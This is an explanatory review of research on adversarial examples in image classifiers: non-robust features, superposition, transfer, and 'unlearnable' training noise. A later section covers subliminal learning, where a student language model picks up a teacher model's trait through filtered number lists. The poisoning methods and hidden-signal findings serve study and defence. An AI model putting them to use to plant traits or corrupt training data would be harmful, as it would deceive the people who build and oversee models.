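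Other researchers have replicated the main finding, but whether networks prefer faint patterns to visible ones depends on the set-up, including the attack. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) reports that, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each number, the network chose the correct class 23.7% of the time and the next class 40.4% of the time, so it relied more on the shapes. With a limit on the total change, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 62.0% accuracy for the random set and 33.4% for the permuted set. All four accuracies for the correct class are well above the 10% expected by chance, which is solid evidence that networks can learn useful faint patterns.

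The permuted set also matters for security. Nakkiran points out that an attacker could perturb each training picture towards a neighbouring class while keeping all the labels correct. By symmetry, a network trained on those pictures should predictably misclassify 43.7% of ordinary test pictures, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer, even though nobody inspecting the training set would see anything wrong.

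### Why one attack can fool several networks

A picture altered to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture (arrangement of layers and connections). Researchers call this *transfer*. Networks trained on similar data may learn the same fragile patterns, which would explain transfer better than quirks unique to each network.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They computed the perturbations for a permuted set against a ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, and trained each architecture on that set. The architectures that then did better on the original test pictures were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. This fits the idea that both results depend on how readily an architecture learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. With only five architectures, though, the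 pattern could have another cause, such as a general similarity to the ResNet-50.

### Copying the first network

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the perturbations might not be essential. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training pictures. He then discarded every picture it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered pictures with wrong labels. A new network trained on these pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set.

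In another version, the labels for pictures of clothing came from a network that could read handwritten digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels read 91% of the test digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them. Training on them is an indirect form of *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another.

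Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is close to their own view. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label some horses on grass "frog", and a second network can learn the association from those mistakes. The second network does well on new pictures only because the first had learned something useful. They also pointed out that their results hold even when the second network has a different architecture, so the perturbations can't simply be passing on the first network's parameters.

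The reply seems right that the patterns are useful, but Wallace's experiment still limits what we can infer from learning on wrong labels. The green background in this example is visible to people, so showing that the useful patterns are faint also requires the small perturbations and the permuted labels.

Later theoretical work gives conditions under which this kind of learning must succeed. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* analyses a network with one hidden layer and finds that even perturbations of a few pixels can contain enough information about the classes to learn from. It assumes that the training pictures are mutually orthogonal, which roughly means that none resembles another. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* drops this assumption. It proves that, for any data distribution, a classifier trained on the mislabelled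 adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled, unaltered examples, provided that the network is wide enough. This result fits Wallace's description as well as the original one, because the perturbations carry over what ordinary training would have learned.

### Ensembles and containments

None of these experiments shows what a useful non-robust feature looks like. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for some in the simplest possible setting, features that are weighted sums of the pixel values. For these, the effect of an attack has an exact formula:

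usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε × (length of the weight vector ÷ standard deviation of the weighted sum),

where ε (epsilon) is the limit on the total change. The formula explains what makes a pattern fragile. If natural pictures hardly differ in how much of the pattern they contain, the standard deviation is small, and a small artificial change is large by comparison.

Goh split CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs into component patterns, from broad patches to fine detail. The finer patterns were more fragile but less useful, and no single component was clearly both fragile and useful. Goh then built useful non-robust features in two ways.

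An *ensemble* adds up many fragile patterns that are each only slightly useful. If 100 patterns each have a correlation of 0.1 with the label and their noise is independent, their sum has a correlation of about 0.71, because the signals add up while the noise partly cancels. Goh thinks ensembles are closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

A *containment* is a mixture like the earlier sum of furriness and a meaningless pixel pattern, in which only the furriness predicts the label. Training on the permuted set distinguishes containments from ensembles. An attack on a containment changes the meaningless pattern but not the fur, so a new network would learn to associate the fur with the wrong class and the meaningless pattern with the new label. Neither association would help it classify the test pictures. An attack on an ensemble, however, changes patterns that do help. Since the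 networks trained on the permuted set did well, containments can't be the main explanation. Goh and the original team agree that the definition still needs improvement.

Nakkiran criticizes the definition more harshly, calling it "vacuous" because every data distribution has non-robust features by this standard. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that gives the same values on all natural data. If so, we learn nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has non-robust features in this sense. The relabelling experiments avoid this problem because they test whether networks learn something from the perturbations that helps them classify new pictures.

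### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

Nakkiran also showed that World 1 is real by attacking one of eleven networks that had the same architecture and training data but different random starting values. Each step of the attack changed the picture to move that network's prediction towards the target class and the other ten networks' predictions, on average, towards the correct class. A pattern that all the networks use for the target class would fool the other ten as well, so this procedure tends to remove it.

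With perturbations limited to 8/255, the new attack fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the standard attack (99.6%). But on a newly trained network, 0.8% of the new attacks worked, compared with 52.1% of the standard ones. Nakkiran then used the new perturbations to make a permuted set and trained a network on it. This network gave the correct class for 2.5% of the test pictures and the next class for 75.9%. It had found nothing useful in the perturbations and had learned to match the shapes to the wrong labels.

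In another of Nakkiran's demonstrations, the data contain no fragile pattern to learn. The pictures are entirely black or entirely white apart from a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a classifier that uses overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network had still been robust after one pass through the training data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

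Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They wrote that they had claimed that fixing bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples as long as useful non-robust features exist. They had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They also took the results as support for their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

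### How many attacks are bugs?

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) turned Nakkiran's distinction into a measurement. For each network they attacked, the researchers trained four more with different random starting values and averaged their answers. They measured how far the attack moved this average answer, using a standard distance between two sets of probabilities, and divided the result by the typical distance between the answers to unaltered pictures of the two classes involved. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the average answer to a cat picture as much as replacing the cat with a real deer typically would. A score near 0 means that the average answer barely changed, so the attack is an *adversarial bug*, specific to the network under attack.

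The share of successful attacks that are bugs falls as the attacks get larger. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 51% of successful attacks scored below 0.05 at 1/255, compared with 32% at 3/255, 10% at 5/255, and 0.1% at 8/255. The smallest successful attacks are therefore often bugs, while at 8/255 the standard attack almost always affects something the networks share. With an adversarially trained network, bugs still made up 26% of successful attacks at 8/255 and became rare (2%) only at 32/255.

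Two further results suggest that the score separates different weaknesses. The researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked pictures, as they had the training pictures. Standard attacks at 16/255 kept their target label 95% of the time. Attacks built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 4% of the time, and the network usually went back to the correct answer.

The other result is for *sharpness-aware minimisation*, a training method that looks for parameter values where small changes don't raise the loss much. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 51% to 9%. But the average change needed to affect the features that networks share stayed at about 3 of the 255 steps, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network. So the method reduces bugs but does little about non-robust features.

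The score is less direct evidence about the data. It measures whether similar networks share a weakness, and the researchers infer that a shared weakness comes from a pattern in the data. They did confirm that a new network learns almost nothing from perturbations with low scores, with accuracy of 11.3% for the random set and 7.8% for the permuted set. But a high score could also come from something else that networks of the same design have in common.

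### Superposition

Superposition is one such possibility. A layer of a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think networks represent features as directions in this space. If there are no more features than dimensions, the directions can all be at right angles, so that changing one feature doesn't affect the others. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. This causes little interference on natural pictures, because most features are absent from any one picture.

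An attacker can choose combinations of features that natural pictures never contain. Suppose the direction for "antlers" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. If a natural picture fully activates two of them, the antler reading rises by 0.2. If an attacker raises all 100 by 0.1 each, the reading rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if real antlers were there. The perturbation would look like noise because it mixes many weakly activated, unrelated features.

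*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they packed in more features per dimension, though its authors were "hesitant to speculate" about how far this explains such examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data, and vulnerability mostly rose as superposition increased. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

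Nobody can yet control how much superposition a real image network has, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Its descriptions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. Attacks also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last group of layers of a ResNet-18, the average number of active features rose from 126 for unaltered pictures to 351 under a strong attack.

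These findings fit the superposition account, but they are also consistent with the account based on non-robust features. If adversarial training makes a network drop many faint patterns, the network will have fewer features to pack into the same space, and that alone should reduce superposition.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test, using an artificial task. Every input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The researchers can therefore recompute the correct answer after an attack, and they count the attack as a success only if that answer hasn't changed. When a network's middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked, and the perturbations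 closely matched the ones predicted from the overlaps (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). In this task, then, having too few dimensions can make a network vulnerable without any change in the data.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they forced the last layer through two dimensions, but that network was only 59% accurate. With ten dimensions, one for each class, accuracy was 89% and the correlation only 0.16. In networks without a forced bottleneck, the correlation reached 0.79 when they used strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary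 for them.

Superposition also has trouble explaining the result on the permuted set. In a purely accidental overlap, as in one of Goh's containments, the antler reading is useful but the unrelated features that disturb it don't predict deer. A new network that learned to associate those features with "deer" would do no better on the test pictures. Gorton and Lewis answer that the perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", so a new network can still learn from them. That may be right, but their experiments don't test it, and it returns to the claim that the perturbations contain patterns useful for new pictures.

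The two accounts are therefore less opposed than their titles suggest. Even in the artificial task, the data influenced which features overlapped. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different starting values arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. That figure rose to 98% when strong correlations led every network to nearly the same arrangement. A real network may well learn many faint patterns because they are useful and also store them in overlapping directions. The superposition account adds that a feature can be fragile because of how a network stores it, even if the property it represents is large and familiar.

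### New pictures from the same dataset

The permuted-set result rules out the explanation that the faint patterns are accidents of the particular training pictures, because such accidents wouldn't help with test pictures that no network had seen. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later for the same ten classes. Accuracy was 55% after training on the random set and 44% after training on the permuted set.

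But the main test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures, so the result doesn't show whether the patterns are features of cats and deer in general or only of the pictures in CIFAR-10. Suppose most of the deer photographs came from a few websites that compressed their images in the same way. Compression could leave a faint trace that predicts "deer" in both the training and test pictures. An attack could add or remove this trace, and a network could learn it from the permuted set and become more accurate on the test set, even though the trace contains no information about the animals themselves.

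## Do the noise-like patterns still work outside the dataset and training method that produced them?

A compression trace like that would work throughout CIFAR-10 but fail on photographs from elsewhere. The most direct way to check whether non-robust features do the same is to train a network on them and test it on pictures that other people collected independently. CIFAR-10.1 nearly meets this requirement, but its makers drew it from the same large collection of web images as CIFAR-10, so the two could share traces of processing.

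Most of the other evidence is less direct. Researchers have tried the patterns with other training methods, corrupted the test pictures, and moved fine detail from one picture to another. Faint cues with a known source, such as a camera lens or a person who added them deliberately, make it easier to judge what it means for a pattern to pass or fail such a test.

### Training without labels

The networks in the relabelling experiments all learned from labelled pictures. In *self-supervised learning*, a network first learns from pictures by solving a task that needs no labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help with this kind of learning too. They were suspicious of patterns that help only with classification, because a backdoor attack can make even a meaningless patch predict a label. In their view, a truly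 useful feature should work under several training methods.

They compared ordinary supervised training with three self-supervised methods:

- *Contrastive learning* makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each picture, and trains the network to represent the two alike while keeping different pictures apart.
- *Masked image modelling* hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
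- A *diffusion model* learns to remove random noise that the training program has added to a picture.

The researchers made robust and non-robust versions of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (small pictures in 200 categories), using Ilyas and colleagues' method for each. For the non-robust versions, they limited the total change to 0.5. After a network had learned from one of these versions, they used the same version, with its labels, to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that can only take weighted sums of what the network computes. They then tested the network and probe together on the original test pictures.

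Some training methods give better classifiers than others even on ordinary pictures, so Li and colleagues used a ratio:

relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the altered pictures ÷ accuracy after training on the original pictures.

The overall score of a dataset version is its lowest relative usefulness under any of the four methods.

| Dataset | Robust version | Non-robust version |
|---|---|---|
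| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

The non-robust version of Tiny-ImageNet scored 0.645 under supervised training but 0.141 with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" tied to one way of training, rather than real features.

Accuracy is still above chance despite the low ratios. In another of their experiments, an ordinary contrastive network classified 78.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. If that figure applies here, the contrastive ratio of 0.433 for the non-robust version means an accuracy of about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing.

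### Does a pattern have to help every training method?

There is reason to expect low scores even if the patterns are real. A picture in the non-robust dataset might look like a ship, contain a faint cat pattern, and have the label "cat". Supervised training uses the label, so it rewards the network for responding to the faint pattern. A self-supervised network gets no label, and the ship makes up nearly all of what it has to match, fill in or restore. If the network ends up representing only the ship, the linear probe can't predict the label, because the ships in this dataset are unrelated to the labels. The robust version doesn't have this problem, since its pictures visibly resemble the class they are labelled with.

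The self-supervised tasks also tend to erase faint patterns. Contrastive learning trains a network to ignore whatever differs between the cropped and recoloured copies of an image, and the noise added for a diffusion model can easily swamp a small perturbation. The tasks would also erase some useful visible cues. A contrastive network trained on randomly recoloured tomatoes would mostly ignore colour, even though colour helps to show whether a tomato is ripe.

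Another worry is that Li and colleagues took the patterns from supervised networks, which favours supervised training. They also ran the test in the other direction. Starting from pictures of pure noise, they extracted faint patterns from networks trained by each self-supervised method, then used these patterns to train new networks by all four methods. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
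|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

The top row is the best evidence for their conclusion. Missing labels can't explain why supervised training got only 18.7% from patterns that gave contrastive learning 60.0%. The other rows are harder to interpret because those patterns weren't very useful even to the method that produced them. The patterns from the masked-image network worked about as well for contrastive learning as for masked image modelling, which doesn't fit the idea that each method has its own patterns.

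Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods. They acknowledge that the distinction between training methods "is not absolute". Attacks built on the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. When the researchers left out the random cropping and recolouring, along with an extra layer that only contrastive training uses, accuracy fell to 59.8%. When they simply pushed the network's representation of each picture away from the original, it fell to 33.2%. An attack aimed directly at the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%.

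I would expect anyone who accepts these results to accept that the training task strongly affects which faint patterns a network learns.

The results don't show whether a pattern has a real connection with its class. The faint deer pattern is informative about deer if it occurs more often in pictures of deer than in other pictures. The permuted-set experiment showed that such patterns do occur more often in pictures of their class, at least within CIFAR-10.

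The same paper retests the "robust" dataset with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. With a total limit of 0.5, a supervised network trained on robustified pictures kept 18.9% accuracy, not far below the 21.9% Ilyas and colleagues reported under a weaker attack. With a limit of 4/255 per number, it kept 12.4%. Self-supervised networks did worse. On a version made with a different robust network, contrastive learning kept 0.2% and masked image modelling 2.7%.

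Ordinary training choices also mattered a lot. Randomly flipping, cropping and recolouring the training pictures raised the supervised network's accuracy under the 0.5 attack from 8.2% to 20.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability, which is consistent with Nakkiran's adversarial bugs.

### Medical images of poorer quality

A different kind of check is to change the test pictures. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeated the random relabelling on five sets of medical images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, with perturbations of up to 4/255. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that common classes don't dominate.

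Networks trained only on the relabelled pictures did much better than chance on all five sets. They reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays where guessing would give 50%. Because the new labels were random, some of this accuracy could come from the robust-feature leakage that Goh measured.

The researchers then tested their networks on versions of the test pictures corrupted by changes such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training.

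| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, original pictures | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted pictures | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans), original pictures | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted pictures | 27.72% | 60.90% |

On these two sets, the ordinary networks lost at least most of their advantage when the pictures were corrupted. Networks trained only on non-robust features mostly fell to just above chance. On PneumoniaMNIST, however, adversarial training didn't give the best results on corrupted pictures, and the network trained only on non-robust features still did well. So patterns that a tiny, carefully chosen change can reverse may survive a good deal of blur and noise.

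Testing a model on corrupted images can't replace testing it on images from a new hospital. Blurring an X-ray removes fine detail whatever its source, but doesn't change the patient, the scanner or the hospital's habits. A faint sign that predicted disease in every hospital would fail this test if blurring erased it, while a pattern left by the scanner could pass if it was coarse enough. The researchers name independently sourced data as a useful further test, and note that training on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap.

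### Pictures on which two networks disagree

Zhang and colleagues sorted ImageNet's validation images into four sets, according to which of two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, classified them correctly. One of the four is the "Spurious Set."

| Set | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 66.14% |
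| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 10.00% |
| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 4.28% |
| Uninformative | Wrong | Wrong | 19.57% |

The name "jammed", like "spurious", implies more than the sorting can establish. It reflects the hypothesis that faint patterns misled the ordinary network, but two ordinary networks with different starting values would also disagree about some pictures.

To test the hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues filtered out fine detail. The ordinary network's accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the jammed set and fell from 100% to 85.1% on the common set. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy on the jammed set starts at zero by construction and no change to the pictures could lower it. Similarly, if everyone who guessed wrong on a true-or-false question guesses again, about half will get it right without having learned anything. It would help to compare the filter's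 effect on the pictures that both networks got wrong, although those are probably harder in general.

Another of their results suggests that chance partly determines which pictures are jammed. After cropping 2% from the edges of the pictures, 738 of the 2,140 jammed pictures were no longer jammed, and 873 others became jammed. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the vulnerability moves from picture to picture without going away. We would also expect this result if many jammed pictures were borderline cases. When two networks had different architectures, typically less than 15% of the pictures jammed for either network were jammed for both.

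A transplant experiment tests most directly whether the patterns work elsewhere. The researchers combined the fine detail of a jammed picture with the coarse content of a picture from the common set. The ordinary network gave the combined picture the jammed picture's wrong label only 0.17% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for labels picked at random from the thousand categories. When the researchers recombined a jammed picture's own two parts, it kept its wrong label 99.9% of the time.

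Fine detail from a jammed picture therefore doesn't produce the same mistake in every picture it is added to. But this was a demanding test. Both networks had already classified the new pictures correctly, so the transplanted detail had to overcome strong evidence for the right answer, and its edges no longer lined up with anything. Under these conditions, a pattern could make the wrong label more likely without making it the top answer.

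### A colour fringe from the lens

Researchers sometimes know exactly where a faint cue comes from. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two square patches from a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. They hoped that the network would have to learn about objects to do this, as someone who recognises a cat's ear and a cat's paw knows that the ear belongs above the paw.

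To prevent easier solutions, they left a gap between the patches and shifted each one at random by up to seven pixels, so that the network couldn't just continue lines and textures from one patch to the other. The network still found another solution, using *chromatic aberration*, which occurs because a lens bends different colours of light by slightly different amounts. In some cameras, this shrinks the green part of the image slightly towards the centre. The direction and size of the mismatch between green and the other colours show where on the lens a patch came from, and comparing the two locations gives the patches' relative position.

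The researchers noticed the problem when the network treated patches as similar because they came from the same part of the frame, regardless of what they showed. To check, they trained another network to predict the position of a single patch. On the 10% of pictures where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. This comparison overstates the network's ability a little, since picking the best pictures lowers the error by itself. More convincingly, the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321 after the researchers removed the colour difference between green and magenta, a change that people can hardly see.

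The same cue turned up in a different task. In *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017), a network learned by comparing a shrunken copy of a whole picture with separate tiles of it, and it could tell the two apart by their colour fringes. Training on a mixture of colour and greyscale pictures reduced the problem. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) instead blurs the colour in each picture but keeps the brightness sharp. This does little visible damage because human eyes are poor at seeing fine colour detail.

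Chromatic aberration complicates the test that Li and colleagues propose. Self-supervised networks learned this faint cue without anyone attacking them, and it helped with more than one training task. It should also work on new photographs taken with similar lenses, but it carries no information about cats. A pattern that comes from the equipment can therefore be useful across tasks and datasets, so broad usefulness does not show that a pattern belongs to the object.

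### Noise that makes pictures useless for training

Other faint cues are entirely artificial. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to prevent companies from training on photographs that people post online. Their method adds noise of at most 8/255 to each picture. It alternates between briefly training a network and adjusting the noise to lower the network's loss further, whereas an adversarial attack raises the loss. Once the noise alone brings the loss close to zero, little error is left to correct, so the network learns little from the rest of the picture. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise classified 19.93% of ordinary test pictures correctly, down from 94.77%.

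Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that such noise works because it is a far simpler cue than anything in the pictures. They trained a linear classifier, which takes weighted sums of pixel values, on the noise alone. It fitted every label for four of the five kinds of noise they examined, and 91.5% of the labels for the fifth. On the CIFAR-10 pictures themselves, it fitted only 49.9%.

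They then made noise without using any pictures. They chose a random point for each class, scattered other points around it, turned each point into a pattern of coloured blocks, and scaled the patterns down to a typical size of 6/255. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with these patterns added correctly classified 13.54% of ordinary test pictures, and three other architectures scored between 10.6% and 28.3%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) exploits the same weakness by using only linear classifiers to make the noise.

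These patterns mean nothing, but networks with different architectures all learned them in preference to the visible objects. This supports Li and colleagues' starting point about backdoors, that a pattern can predict a dataset's labels without being informative about the world. A network trained on unlearnable pictures fails on ordinary ones, which don't contain the noise. In the relabelling experiments, however, a network trained on the permuted set does fairly well on ordinary pictures, so its patterns must already occur in them.

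How well the noise works depends on the data and the training method. In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) added noise made for CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers. A network trained on these photographs still reached only 27.6% accuracy, though noise made for the house numbers held it to 11.6%. The kind of noise that Yu and colleagues made without using any pictures transferred between the datasets with almost no loss of effect. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that adversarial training can overcome the original noise. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that the noise is considerably less effective when training starts from a network whose early layers are already trained and are kept fixed.

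In Ren and colleagues' experiments, Huang and colleagues' noise cut the accuracy of supervised training from 93.8% to 14.7% but barely affected contrastive learning, whose accuracy fell by 0.2%. This suggests a test of the comparison between non-robust features and backdoor patterns. If the two were the same sort of thing, adding non-robust features to the training pictures should also make little difference to contrastive learning.

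Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) report in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* that a contrastive network reached 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on unaltered images, and 89.0% after training on images with the noise of Huang and colleagues. Adversarial perturbations computed against a supervised network reduced accuracy much further, to 48.4% when they aimed at a particular wrong class and 41.5% when they only raised the loss. The contrastive network must therefore have responded to patterns that came from a supervised one.

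That counts against the idea that such patterns matter only to the training method they came from, though the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 to every number in an image. The combined size of these changes can reach about 1.74, more than three times the limit of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used. A pattern can also spoil contrastive learning without being one that a network could learn to classify from.

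Wang and colleagues also designed noise that works against both kinds of training. They used Huang and colleagues' method but computed the noise on strongly cropped and recoloured copies of the pictures, like those that contrastive learning uses. This noise lowered the contrastive network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 38.9 percentage points. A faint pattern's effect on contrastive learning therefore seems to depend largely on whether the pattern survives the cropping and recolouring.

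### Preferences hidden in numbers

A parallel case in language models is *subliminal learning*, where the patterns are in text. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. One model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may now answer "cat".

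The effect depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a training method that lets a model's parameters change in only a few directions, and not when they trained all the parameters without that restriction. It also depended on the context. A student trained with its model's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same instruction, and in 12.9% when the test had none. Without this training, the figure was 8.9%.

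Later work shows that LoRA is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a small model without it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 25,800 number lists. The student named the cat 87% of the time with the most restricted form of LoRA and 3% when all parameters could change freely. But the effect also became stronger with other techniques that limit how far a model changes, and with more data.

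Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differed in starting parameters, training data order, or both. For each pairing, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
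|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared origin therefore helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. When the teacher and student were Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14% of students still beat every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible reason why a shared origin helps. The teacher's preference corresponds to a direction in its internal activity, and pushing a model in that direction helps it predict the teacher's numbers most reliably when the direction and the numbers come from the same model.

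Part of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of a list. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only between 5% and 36% in OLMo. Lists that look random to a reader can still have unusual number frequencies that anyone could find by counting.

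The parallel with images is only partial. The useful patterns in the permuted set worked for networks with different starting parameters and architectures, and they helped to classify real photographs. The numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats contain information about the teacher, not about cats. This case is closer to Wallace's experiment, in which a second network learned from the first one's mistakes.

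*Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a case in which the trait is a real skill, counting the letters in words. The researchers trained a teacher to do this, then trained students on its answers to 11,000 filtered prompts. In one set-up, a student built on the same base model as the teacher reached 59.8% on letter counting, 32.5 points above its starting score. A student built on a different base model reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting brought that model to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill but did not pick it up from the teacher's answers. A hidden signal can therefore convey a real skill and still not work on a different model.

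## Is a cue that people cannot see the same as a cue that a tiny change destroys?

People who only read a teacher model's lists of numbers miss a signal that they could partly find by counting. So whether people perceive a cue depends on who is looking, for how long, and with what instructions. Whether a tiny change destroys the cue depends on the feature and the size of the change, not on the viewer.

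Ilyas and colleagues connect the two when they call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The "thus" is a reasonable inference. If people could read a cue directly from a picture, a perturbation that reversed the cue would change what they read. But attackers keep perturbations small so that the picture looks the same, so it seems that people weren't reading the cue.

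This argument assumes that people can't see any change within the attacker's limit, which only experiments on people can check. It also equates a feature with the pattern that normally activates it. A network's whisker detector might respond both to real whiskers and to a faint disturbance that looks nothing like them. The detector would then be fragile, although people can see the whiskers it normally responds to. Even if every fragile cue were invisible, some invisible cues could still survive tiny changes.

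### Fragile detectors for visible things

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, looked for features like the whisker detector. They distinguish three types:

- *Type A* features are robust, such as one that responds to the shape of a whole dog.
- *Type B* features are non-robust but respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose.
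- *Type C* features are non-robust and respond to artefacts in the dataset that have nothing to do with the robust features.

To tell Type B from Type C, they trained networks on the random and permuted sets, in which only the non-robust features should predict the right class. They then tested these networks on "robustified" pictures, rebuilt to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. These pictures should contain nothing useful to a network that had learned only Type C features. A network trained on the permuted set should do worse than chance, because it would have learned to link the robust features to the wrong classes.

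The column headings give the total change that the network used for robustifying had learned to withstand. ImageNet-9 contains small pictures of nine kinds of animal. Chance accuracy is 10% for CIFAR-10 and about 11% for ImageNet-9.

| Training set | Ordinary test pictures | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, permuted | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
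| ImageNet-9, random | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, permuted | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

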